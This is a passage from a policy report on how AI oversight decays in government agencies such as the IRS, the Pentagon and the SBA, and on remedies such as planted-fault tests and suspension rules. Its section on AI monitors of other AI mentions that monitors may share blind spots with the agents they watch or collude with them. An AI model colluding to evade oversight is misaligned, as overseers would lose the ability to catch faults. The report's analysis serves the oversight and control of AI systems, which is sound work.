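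An auditor who finds an empty post or an outdated register has to work out whether the oversight decayed, a government cut it deliberately, or the public body never had it. The three cases look much the same on the day of the audit, but they need different remedies, since a refresher course can't bring back a team that the government has cut.

### The tax agency's AI governance team

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses AI to answer taxpayers' questions and to help choose which returns to audit. In November 2024, its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, urged it in *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* to set up its new AI governance structure faster, and IRS managers agreed.

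The IRS created a team to govern its use of AI in 2024, and the staff cuts of 2025 removed more than three-quarters of that team's people, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the agency published in March. The team kept a register of the agency's AI and helped other units follow federal rules. Those who left included contractors who had helped with oversight work such as updating the register. Meanwhile the register grew from 107 uses of AI in December 2024 to 126 in June 2025, so each remaining person had at least 4.7 times as many uses to look after.

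In 2024 the team started to review the quality of each register entry, which meant meeting the people responsible for the system, but it suspended these reviews in early 2025 for lack of staff. By May it was accepting entries that gave only a name, a contact and a business unit. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries, a number equal to about half of the active uses. Nearly a tenth of the uses had no stated status or stage of development, so the register did not show whether those systems were running.

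The IRS suspended its central reviews of individual AI systems in March 2025 and left oversight to the units that used them. It was responding to changing federal guidance, after the new administration had rescinded the executive order behind the earlier rules. In February 2026 the agency brought back expert review, but only for high-impact systems.

Most of this loss came from cuts, and the governance team was too new to tell how long it would have lasted without them. Some of the weaknesses were unrelated to the cuts. The team's checklist did not include checking whether each entry covered a single use. One entry described a tool built to select tax returns for research, but two other units now used it to choose taxpayers for audits. IRS officials thought one entry was enough because the goals were similar, but GAO disagreed because a new use can carry new risks. The same problem would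 arise with the housing team that borrowed the benefits office's fraud scores.

Cuts elsewhere in the agency also weakened oversight. The procurement office lost more than 40% of its staff between May and June 2025, although about 80% of the agency's AI uses involved some contracting. When the Treasury demanded that officials justify individual contracts, they struggled to answer some questions because the people who knew the technical details had left. IRS officials also expected to do fewer tax audits, which would give them fewer results for retraining their models. The benefits office would have a similar problem if it stopped its random checks.

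A count of employees would miss much of the loss of experience. Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, reports that TIGTA found the IRS's total headcount was still in line with its history, but the cuts had come quickly and many experienced people had left.

*Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a later TIGTA finding that the IRS's data on chatbot performance were unreliable, which limited the agency's ability to tell whether the chatbots worked. According to GAO, taxpayers' sessions with the agency's voice bots and chatbots rose from about 5 million in the 2024 filing season to nearly 25 million in 2025. The unreliable data bear more directly on oversight capacity than anything else auditors found at the IRS, because an agency can't notice a fall in performance that it can't measure. The finding doesn't establish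 that oversight decayed, though, since the data may have been unreliable from the start.

*IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a new review, which found that the IRS was using AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. A system that has never been assessed has no earlier assessment to go out of date, but an agency can still fall behind without losing staff if it adopts AI systems faster than it can review them.

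### The Pentagon's council and its empty posts

The Pentagon has been building its oversight for longer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of military AI published in October 2026, traces this work to ethical principles the department adopted in February 2020. A Responsible AI Working Council followed in May 2021 so that the armed services and defence agencies could solve problems together. In 2022 the department set out 64 pieces of work to put the principles into practice.

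The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the GAO review, says officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems that they thought collaboration would have eased. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and had difficulty learning about other services' practices.

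The council seems to have lapsed through gradual neglect. Its members had other work, no rule required them to meet, and nobody is reported to have abolished it. It recovered within a year, but GAO warned that it could lapse again because it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

The office that runs the programme has also been short-staffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three had been filled by February 2026. Two months later, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were still unfinished.

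The office may be short of staff because it had eight people in 2024 and has since lost most of them. It may also never have had more than three, in which case the memo described capacity that did not exist. The second explanation is plausible because GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce or say which posts needed AI skills.

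Politics probably also played a part. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI officer, who had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The memo ordering the move described it as a way to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. This helps explain why the posts were still empty in 2026, but not why the office had failed to fill them in the previous two years.

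GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

| Question about the selected system | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of its requirements match the department's responsible AI principles? | 4 said none did |

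The three respondents who did not know about monitoring may have worked on systems that nobody planned to monitor, or a colleague may have had a plan they had not seen. Either way, it is worrying if the person answering for a system can't say who will monitor it. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, when the council was not meeting or had barely resumed, so the answers may be worse than they would have been a year earlier or later.

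GAO cautioned that the ten systems do not represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%.

Some results were more positive. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

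### A register whose history nobody could explain

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to and advises small firms, is the clearest example of lost knowledge. Federal rules on publishing AI registers date back to a 2020 executive order. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the SBA released its first public register in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline.

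GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* found that from 2021 to 2023, officials believed the SBA had no AI it needed to report. They had not asked about AI outside the technology office, so they missed a machine learning system that the agency had been using to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. The SBA had never been able to keep a complete register, so its failure to do so in those years was not a decline.

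The SBA did better in 2024, when it introduced a form for collecting AI uses from the whole agency and compiled an internal list of 21. It promised on its website to publish a register by December, but none appeared. Officials could not tell GAO why, whether the agency had sent its list to OMB, or whether any policy had governed the process. Nobody had documented the key decisions, and the staff responsible had left. In February 2026 the agency was still working out who should take over their duties.

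This fits the earlier research on organisational memory, since the SBA still had the list but no longer had anyone who could explain what had happened to it. But the SBA may have left the list unpublished on purpose. It paused all its AI uses in March 2025 so that a new chief information officer could review them against new executive orders and priorities. Someone may also have decided in 2024 not to publish the list. GAO could not tell whether the omission was deliberate, because there was no record of a decision and nobody left to ask.

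The immediate harm was probably small. By March 2025, every system on the 2024 list had been paused or retired, or had never gone into use, and the seven uses in the 2026 register were at an early stage. The same loss would matter far more at an agency that still used AI to decide who received a loan.

Officials at one agency told GAO that it had built an AI tool for market research but could not afford to maintain it. This example concerns an AI system rather than its oversight, but it suggests that the old problem of covering recurrent costs applies to AI too.

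### Who met the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI. The table shows their status later that month.

| Agency | What it had done |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact system, which removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed systems, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
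| NASA | Said its one high-impact system was ready, though its register showed unfinished work |
| State | Retired one of three systems, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had not finished the work on its one deployed high-impact system |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact |
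| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any AI use, but did not classify its systems by risk |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, SBA | Identified no high-impact systems |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had not posted an updated register |

Reclassifying a system around the deadline can be correct, but it looks suspicious because it removes the duty to follow the practices. An assistant that summarises meetings would not usually count as high-impact, but it might if staff used it to rank benefit claims. Someone therefore has to check how staff use the tool, because a public register can't show this.

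One safeguard is in the current IRS policy on AI governance, which lets a senior adviser override a finding that a system is not high-impact. This is still an internal check and will work only if the adviser has the time and standing to disagree with colleagues.

Agencies rarely used formal waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a document search tool that was not classed as high-impact. The low number is hard to interpret, since an agency that reclassifies a system as not high-impact no longer needs a waiver for it.

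The departments that published nothing include some of the most intrusive users of AI. Homeland Security's agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them from their faces. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, which may explain part of the delay. But the Center for Democracy & Technology's Quinn Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

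An agency that misses a deadline for the first time has usually not finished building its oversight, which is different from letting it decay. Older evidence suggests that unfinished oversight is common. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI rules could be verified. Nearly half of the agencies had not published a required register, even though they were demonstrably using machine learning. Some small agencies were still at an early stage in 2025, including the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which was developing its procedures for high-impact AI and waivers.

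### Where oversight improved

The Department of Veterans Affairs has made visible progress. In December 2023, GAO told it to fix missing and incorrect information in its AI register. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, told Congress that the department had still not fixed the register by September 2025, even though its reported uses of AI had risen from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024. By April 2026, the department had published its risk management work for 90 high-impact systems, some of which help staff review colonoscopy and breast examination results.

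The deadline probably helped, because the department would otherwise have had to stop using those systems. But nobody has tested whether the department's staff would notice if one of the colonoscopy tools began to miss growths.

The IRS has also repaired some of its oversight. After GAO found in 2025 that the register omitted AI used by ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, the IRS started adding entries for it. Its February 2026 policy explains more clearly when the rules cover contractors' AI. The IRS also agreed to all eight recommendations in GAO's review, including one to identify its skills gaps and plan how to fill them. That recommendation will be difficult to carry out under a hiring freeze, and the agency was relying on training its remaining staff.

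GAO had recommended that the Pentagon develop a more comprehensive AI strategy, and it closed the recommendation as implemented after the department issued a new strategy in November 2023. The strategy covered governance and monitoring, but the working council stopped meeting about a year later.

Several of these improvements followed an audit or a legal duty with a deadline. That is encouraging, but auditors are most likely to record progress at agencies they have already criticised. An agency that improved or got worse without an auditor noticing would not appear in this evidence.

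### What part contractors played

GAO's findings show no case at the IRS, the Pentagon or the SBA in which a consultancy set up the oversight and then left on schedule. The closest parallel is an IRS team under the chief technology officer, which was supporting 11 AI projects in January 2025. By May the team had lost half its staff, and the agency had not renewed two contracts that supplied more people. The team then paused or suspended its support for ten of the 11 projects.

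This case shows how quickly work can stop when contractors and employees leave together, but not how much of the loss was due to the contractors. The team was also developing AI rather than overseeing it. The governance team is a more relevant example because it lost contractors who worked on the register itself. GAO does not say how many contractors left, so the evidence for capacity substitution is only suggestive.

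The problems caused by contractors who stayed are better documented. IRS officials did not know that ID.me was using AI in its service. Criminal investigators had several contracted AI tools that were missing from the register. Officials responsible for missing entries said they had not realised that the governance process applied to contracted AI, and the procurement office had not checked thousands of contract documents for other AI tools. Even well-trained staff can't oversee systems that their agency does not know it has. At the Pentagon, an Air Force official complained that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms.

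GAO's review of AI purchases also found that agencies did not regularly collect and share lessons from these contracts, and that some struggled to find technical experts to judge contractors' proposals. HSToday's *GAO* lists four agencies whose policies did not require staff to record such lessons: the General Services Administration and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. If the person who negotiated good testing rights leaves, the next buyer may have to rediscover the need for them.

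### Dutch cases

The US audits cover a single government during a period of large staff cuts and changing rules. In a country with a steadier civil service, more of the failures might come from neglect or poor design and fewer from deliberate cuts.

The Dutch cases described earlier suggest this, though there are only three. The probation service's risk tool was faulty from its launch and nobody checked it regularly, so there was little oversight that could have decayed. The Dutch audit office's warning about the benefits agency also concerned a flaw in the arrangements. Neither case shows that staff had become worse at their work.

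A consultant managed Amsterdam's pilot, so the city's decision to drop its welfare model is weak evidence of what the city could have done alone two years later. The decision does show that a public body can use outside help to deliver a system and still reject that system.

### Why single audits cannot show a trend

A single audit cannot show whether oversight is getting better or worse, because it records the state of oversight on only one date. Explaining that state also requires knowing what came before. To measure decay, an auditor would have to ask the same questions about the same kind of systems at least twice, and preferably test whether staff can catch a planted fault.

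Small samples would make even a repeated survey hard to interpret. If GAO asked about ten Pentagon systems again in 2027 and the number of "unsure" answers about monitoring fell from three to zero, the change could still be due to chance. With three "unsure" answers among the 20 across both surveys, chance alone would put all three in the first survey about 11% of the time. With 100 systems in each survey, a fall from 30 unsure answers to ten would be much harder to attribute to chance.

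The registers are updated every year, but a longer register does not necessarily mean that an agency is using more AI, partly because the definitions change. Under federal guidance, agencies had to include all regression models, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. Some of the growth also comes from staff finding old systems. At the IRS, 43 uses of AI began before August 2022 but did not enter the internal register until 2023 or later. Another, which looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, began in November 2022 but did not appear until June 2025.

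## Arrangements that keep oversight working for years

An office can lose money, skill and its managers' attention at the same time, while its AI system also changes. A simple model shows how moderate losses combine into a large one, and which loss the office should fix first.

### A model of combined losses

The numbers in this model are hypothetical. A large benefits office uses an AI tool with a fault that affects a share p of claims. Each month, reviewers check a random sample of n claims and recognise a share s of the faulty ones they see. Each claim they check therefore has a probability ps of exposing the fault, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ps)^n. If managers act on a warning with probability a, the chance that the office deals with the fault in a given month is:

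a × [1 − (1 − ps)^n]

Suppose that at handover a fault affects 1% of cases, reviewers check 800 cases and spot the fault in 60% of the affected ones, and managers act on 90% of warnings. The chance that the office detects the fault and acts on it is then 89%. Over the next two years, the reviewers get out of practice and spot the fault in only 30% of the affected cases they check. Budget cuts reduce the number of cases checked to 200, and managers act on only half of the warnings. The chance falls to 23%, although the office still has reviewers, a schedule of checks and a stop procedure.

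The formula assumes that misses are random, so a reviewer who overlooks one faulty claim may still recognise the next. But perhaps reviewers recognise every example of the kinds of fault they know and none of the others. In that case s is the chance that they know the kind of fault, and the formula becomes a × s × [1 − (1 − p)^n]. The table shows what each repair would achieve after two years.

| Repair | Chance if misses are random | Chance if reviewers either know the fault or don't |
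|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 13% |
| Retrain reviewers (s back to 60%) | 35% | 26% |
| Review more claims (n back to 800) | 45% | 15% |
| Get managers to act (a back to 0.9) | 41% | 23% |
| Review more claims and get managers to act | 82% | 27% |
| Retrain reviewers and get managers to act | 63% | 47% |
| All three, as at handover | 89% | 54% |

Reviewing more claims helps most if reviewers miss faults at random, but it achieves almost nothing if they don't know what to look for. The rent fault probably belongs in the right-hand column, where retraining helps most, because an investigator who sees nothing odd in one blank rent field will pass the next one too. Getting managers to act is nearly as effective as the best repair in both columns and needs no extra reviewers, whereas reviewing 800 claims instead of 200 would take about four more full-time staff at an hour per claim. An office that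 doesn't know why its reviewers miss faults should therefore start with its managers.

The model also assumes that one recognised claim is enough to trigger a warning. If misses are random but reviewers wait until they have recognised two claims in the same month, the chance of a warning falls from 86% at handover to 6% two years later. The model leaves out false alarms, which would give managers good reason to ignore some warnings.

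Small offices start with much weaker oversight. The benefits office with two investigators checks only 20 random claims a month, so even if its skills and management were as good as at handover, it would have a 10% chance each month of dealing with the fault.

### Projects that left lasting ability behind

In Timor-Leste, da Silva and Fernandez spent two years studying government systems for finance, justice and education. The justice project came closest to independence from its supplier. The foreign company that built the software also taught programming to local IT officials, who could then extend the system themselves. This reduced maintenance and licence costs.

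The project team worked slowly. It mapped the existing paper process, had the head of the institution approve the design, and showed prototypes to future users before programmers wrote the full system. Staff learned the software partly by entering old cases. Da Silva and Fernandez also report that officials prepared a yearly maintenance budget for parliament to approve, set up a permanent unit to advise on maintenance and training, and promoted some of the IT specialists.

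Leaders supported these systems partly because they gained recognition from them. The finance project launched its public web portals at an international forum that Tony Blair attended, and the UN Secretary-General appointed the minister responsible to a high-level panel. AI oversight rarely brings leaders that kind of recognition because it succeeds by preventing harm.

The study followed the projects while teams built the systems and handed them over, so it can't show whether the systems were still running five years later. The programmers would also keep only part of their independence with AI. An analyst who can program could raise the dashboard's alert threshold from 45 frauds to 70 after a model change, but could not repair a model that runs on the supplier's computers.

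DHIS2, the health data platform, has a much longer record. Its developers in Oslo coordinate 23 local groups across Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, which have helped health ministries run the software for more than a decade. According to DHIS2, 75 countries use it nationwide, and 59 used it in their Covid response. Many of them adapted their existing systems within weeks or days, without hiring foreign consultants. By the network's own informal count, all the national systems stayed online through the 2025 aid cuts.

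The local groups never left, though, so DHIS2 is better evidence for permanent regional support than for a successful handover. The network also relies on money from international health bodies and development agencies, which have paid for most of the Oslo centre's work. The centre is now trying to get contributions from the countries that use the software.

The best evidence on how to end a project comes from the Tufts study of food-aid projects. Rogers and Coates found that activities were more likely to last if local people had run them alone for a while before the project team left. In Kenya, the charity CARE trained community savings groups for a year, then let them manage themselves well before it left, while remaining available for advice. Most of the groups carried on, and some grew.

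Farming projects in Honduras provide a rough comparison. Two withdrew gradually and gave farmers at least a year of selling on their own, while another provided marketing help until the end. Farmers in the areas where support ended gradually were more likely to report sales afterwards. But the methods were not randomly assigned, and the savings groups may have lasted mainly because their members made a profit.

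A gradual exit didn't always work. Two of the Honduran projects had connected volunteer health workers to government clinics before they ended, but in the second year the government ran out of money for the workers' travel, and the arrangement broke down. Rogers and Coates concluded that no project in their study achieved lasting results unless money, skills and motivation were all in place before it ended.

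### What the remedies would cost

The table gives invented costs for the small benefits office, whose governance project cost 500,000. The remedies overlap, so an office that adopted all of them would pay less than the sum of their costs.

| Remedy | What it mainly protects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent posts and a budget line before launch | Number of reviews, skill | 170,000 a year |
| Staff run the checks alone before the final payment | Skill | 6,000 once, for six days of consultants' advice |
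| Planted faults, five a month | Skill | 3,000 a year in reviewers' time |
| Unannounced outside check | Managers' response | 2,000 a year, for two days |
| Analysts shared among 20 offices | Number of reviews, skill | 20,000 a year for each office |
| Reviews at 12, 24 and 36 months | All three | 15,000 in total |
| Suspension of the tool when oversight lapses | Managers' response | About 40 fewer frauds found for each month of suspension |

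### Posts and money before launch

The office can approve the analyst's post and the running costs before it switches on the tool. A project in Kenya shows why the timing may matter. Its animal-health workers charged fees from the start, and people kept using their services after the project ended. Its farm advisers gave free advice until the project team left, then began to charge. Farmers resisted paying, and the advisers ended up serving fewer households. The late fee was only part of the problem, because farmers also thought the advice had become less useful once the advisers lost access to new information.

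A finance department may react the same way to an analyst whose salary first appears in its budget after a project has paid it for a year. The office could avoid this by paying a quarter of the salary from its own budget when the project starts and all of it by the end.

The main objection to funding oversight in advance is that the office commits money before it knows whether the tool is worth keeping. It could reduce that risk by ending the funding if it drops the tool. An approved oversight post can also stay empty, as most posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI office did. The manager who can stop the tool will probably leave the job within three years, so the office should train a deputy from the start.

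### A trial period before the final payment

In a nine-month contract, the consultants could finish building by the sixth month. The office's staff would then run every check for three months while the consultants answered questions but did none of the work. The office would hold back perhaps a fifth of the fee until the staff had shown they could find and correct faults.

Three months without an incident would be weak evidence that oversight works, because the staff might not encounter a real fault in that time. Someone other than the consultants therefore has to plant faults, including one that requires the manager to switch off the tool. If the consultants chose the faults, they could train the staff to pass the test.

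Consultants can reasonably object that their fee would depend on people they did not choose. If the office leaves the analyst's post empty, the staff will fail the trial however well they were taught, so the contract should release the payment if the office hasn't supplied the staff it promised. Firms will probably still charge more for the added risk. The strict payment terms in Britain's health service IT programme also encouraged contractors to hide errors, so the trial should reward consultants for reporting problems early.

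### Planted faults

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. Software inserts pictures of guns or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners at once if they have found one. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted items on average (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under European rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before resuming work if their score is too low.

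Planted targets may also improve people's attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare target letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 32 students, the researchers added 50 planted targets and measured performance only on the other images. The students found 75.6% of the targets in those images, compared with 68.0% when no targets were planted, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

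Eye tracking suggested that this happened because the students looked sooner at letters resembling the target that the researchers planted most often, not because they looked at more letters. In another experiment, with 160 students, planting one kind of target did not help people find a kind that the researchers never planted. An office that plants only wrong incomes may therefore catch more wrong incomes but still overlook blank rents. Offices should plant many kinds of fault and change them often.

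Searching for letters is very different from reviewing benefit claims, so the size of the gain may not be the same. Planted targets also made up between a sixth and a quarter of all the images the students saw. To match that share, an office that reviews 20 claims a month would have to add four to seven planted claims.

Five planted claims a month add up to 30 in half a year. If staff catch 18 of them, their true detection rate could be from about 42% to 75%. If they caught 15 in the next half-year, chance could explain the drop, but a drop to nine would be hard to explain that way. The office would therefore notice a collapse in skill but could miss a gradual decline for a year or more.

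The test also has to resemble real work. Screeners who rated 600 of the airport images judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags. People may spot such images because they look fake, which would make the 88% too high.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) also warns that tests with planted flaws probably overstate how well people detect real ones, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. It still recommends these tests for AI companies, noting that US clinical laboratories must already process samples whose known results the regulator withholds. Several AI companies have tested their automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the people who back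 up those monitors.

Planting single claims is not enough for the benefits office, because a reviewer can't see the rent fault's main symptom in one claim. Once a year, someone could also feed the dashboard a month of altered data in which the number of frauds falls from 60 to 25. The test should continue until the analyst has warned the manager and the manager has decided what to do, so that it covers a as well as s. Someone has to keep a list of the planted claims and remove them before they affect a real payment.

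In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with experiments on human overseers. A checklist is cheap but does not show whether overseers can catch errors. A proper experiment requires specialists in psychology or user research, and its results may not apply to another office. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing people where its answers are unclear. How often to repeat the tests is an open question, but an office could reasonably do so after each major model update and whenever a key reviewer leaves.

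### Unannounced checks and later reviews

An outside inspector who arrives unannounced can find things that the office's own records do not show. Surprise visits in Udaipur revealed the nurses' real attendance, and a surprise security check in Malawi found the budget system's firewall open. In the benefits office, the inspector could ask the analyst to explain last month's figures, check whether the manager was right to dismiss a few of the closed warnings, and ask to see someone stop the tool.

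No known study has tested this remedy on AI oversight. Its main weakness is that an accurate report may change nothing, as six years of flagging weak schools in Punjab showed. The inspector should therefore report to someone who can overrule the tool's manager. Frequent surprise visits can also make staff defensive, so one or two a year may work better than monthly visits.

Reviews at 12, 24 and 36 months after handover would show whether oversight is decaying. *Fostering Values-Driven Sustainability Through an Ex-Post Evaluation Capacities Lens* (Cekan/ova, 2023) estimates that the aid industry has checked fewer than 1% of its projects for lasting results. Cekan/ova's group studied evaluations by 39 organisations and found that most results fell by 10% to 90% as early as two years after projects closed. Japan's aid agency has made more than 2,500 return visits, so they are practical on a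 large scale.

The review timing suits the benefits office, which will have drawn up its first budget without project money by month 12 and will probably have lost several key people by month 36. A single review at 12 months would have missed the Honduran health workers' loss of travel money in the second year. Each review should repeat the planted-fault test from the month after the consultants left, with new examples of equal difficulty so that the scores are comparable.

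Rogers and Coates note that long-term evidence is lacking partly because donors tie evaluation money to the project period. The benefits office should therefore set aside the 15,000, or 3% of the project's price, before the project budget closes. It should also hire reviewers who cannot win the contract to fix any problems they find.

Yearly reviews are too slow to protect claimants directly. A fault that appears a week after one review could harm people for almost a year before the next, so the reviews can only supplement the monthly checks.

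### Shared teams for small bodies

A small office may need only a quarter of an analyst's time. If 20 such offices shared a team of five analysts, each would pay 20,000 a year instead of 80,000 for its own analyst. An office is also far less likely to lose all its knowledge through resignations if it relies on five analysts rather than one.

Sharing can also greatly improve detection if the offices use the same tool. Twenty offices that each check 20 claims a month produce 400 reviews. With the skill and management of the first year, they have an 82% chance each month of dealing with a fault that affects 1% of claims in every office, compared with 10% for one office alone. This holds only if misses are random and the team compares results across offices. Pooling reviews would not help much with the rent fault, because it came from one office's own claim form.

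The DHIS2 network suggests that regional support can last for decades, but only if someone keeps paying for it. A shared team may give most of its attention to its largest member, and its analysts may not know that an office has just changed the form it uses. They also have no power over the offices' managers. Each office therefore still needs someone to tell the team about local changes, and a manager who can stop the tool.

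### Suspending the tool when oversight lapses

Oversight usually stops because the office faces no consequences for letting it lapse. A suspension rule would change that by suspending use of the tool if, for example, nobody has completed a monthly review for 60 days, the manager's post is vacant and has no deputy, or staff have failed two planted-fault tests in a row. A director who wants to keep using the tool would then have a reason to protect the analyst's salary.

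The rule has precedents. Airports take screeners off the job until they pass a test, and US federal agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices. But nobody seems to have tested whether the threat of suspension keeps oversight going.

The Udaipur experiment suggests that if a lapse threatens a tool everyone depends on, staff may record reviews they never did, and managers may grant exceptions. The triggers should therefore depend on facts that someone outside the office can check, and a person who doesn't benefit from the tool should approve any exception. The supplier could also build the rule into the software, so that it stops producing new lists when test results are overdue.

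Suspension can also do harm. The benefits office could tolerate it for a few weeks, but a hospital that switches off a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain could miss patients who need urgent treatment. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a clinical lead who informs the supplier of a problem and suspends AI only for the kinds of case it affects. A hospital could also require a second doctor to read each scan until oversight is working again.

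The threat is credible only if the office can manage without the tool. The Dutch probation service took about seven months to stop using its faulty risk tool. The benefits office could switch off its fraud tool for a week every year as a drill. It would lose about ten fraud findings, but its investigators would practise choosing claims by hand and its manager would practise the stop procedure.

### AI tools that monitor other AI

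An AI monitor can read all 10,000 of the office's claims each month instead of 20. If 1% of claims are faulty and the monitor catches only 5% of those, missing the rest at random, it still has a 99% chance of flagging at least one. It can also take over the repeat tests after each update.

Checking more claims doesn't help if the monitor can't detect the fault in question. The monitor could also overwhelm the analyst. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound claims, it will produce 99 false alarms a month alongside five correct flags. Combining related flags into a single warning would help, because an analyst can investigate "blank rents have risen sharply" much faster than 104 separate claims.

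AI companies already rely heavily on such monitors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. At that rate, an incident with 5,000 flags would take about two years to clear, although a company would presumably work faster in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that monitors may share blind spots with the AI agents they watch, or even collude with them. Public bodies have far fewer records to review, but a fraud tool and its monitor could also share blind spots or collude if they use the same underlying model.

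Stopping an AI agent may take longer than detecting a problem with it. In one OpenAI incident they describe, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. In the model's terms, AI can raise n enormously and often s as well, but the office still needs somebody to act.

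Monitoring matters more for an agent that works through several steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking an agent's final output does not reliably catch its errors, so people need to supervise it while it runs. Nobody could watch every step of 10,000 claims, but an automated monitor could, and it could pause the agent for a person's approval before a high-stakes or irreversible step, such as stopping someone's housing payment.

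The monitor could safely take some actions on its own. For example, if the share of claims with a blank rent jumps from 2% to 30% overnight, it could hold back the next list until someone has checked it. A one-day pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. A person with authority should still decide whether to restart the tool, accept a known risk, allow a new use, or end a control. These decisions require weighing harm to some people against benefits to others, and the public must be able to hold someone responsible for them.

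Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies list the decisions that only people may make, then test those people by planting flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. A public body could do the same. If the benefits office's manager approves a deliberately bad case for accepting a risk, the office learns that requiring human approval is not providing much protection.

Staff also need to keep practising, and Gaube and colleagues argue that this takes deliberate investment. Some of the planted faults should therefore bypass the monitor and go to the reviewers.

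### When a control should end

An office should retire some of its controls, because if it keeps every check it has introduced, its reviewers will spend time on old risks and have less left for new ones.

An office must keep a tool's records after retiring the tool, because a claimant may appeal against a decision a year later. A post by the adviser Rhonda Farrell on GovLoop, a website for government staff, recommends recording every change of model and requiring suppliers to hand over data when a contract ends. The post also promotes planning for the retirement of AI tools as a new business for consultants, but an office without these records could struggle to explain its old decisions.

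When a check never finds anything, faults may be rare or reviewers may be missing them. Suppose the benefits office reviews 20 random claims a month for two years and finds no faults in 480 claims. If its reviewers recognise every fault, the true fault rate is probably below about 0.6%. If they recognise only 30% of faults, the rate could be as high as 2%, or about 200 claims a month. The office should therefore check how many planted faults its reviewers catch before it concludes that faults are rare.

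A director who wants to end a check should write down why it exists, what has changed and what would justify bringing it back. The office could then do half as much checking for six months before stopping, and keep the instructions in case it needs to restart the check. Someone other than the tool's manager should approve the decision, since the manager gains most from having fewer checks.

Some controls can end because a permanent fix has replaced them. In Bolivia, people stopped planting trees when the project's food payments ended, but the forests they had planted remained. Similarly, if the benefits office made its claim form reject a blank rent field, it could stop checking for blanks every month, provided that someone tests the form whenever the office redesigns it.
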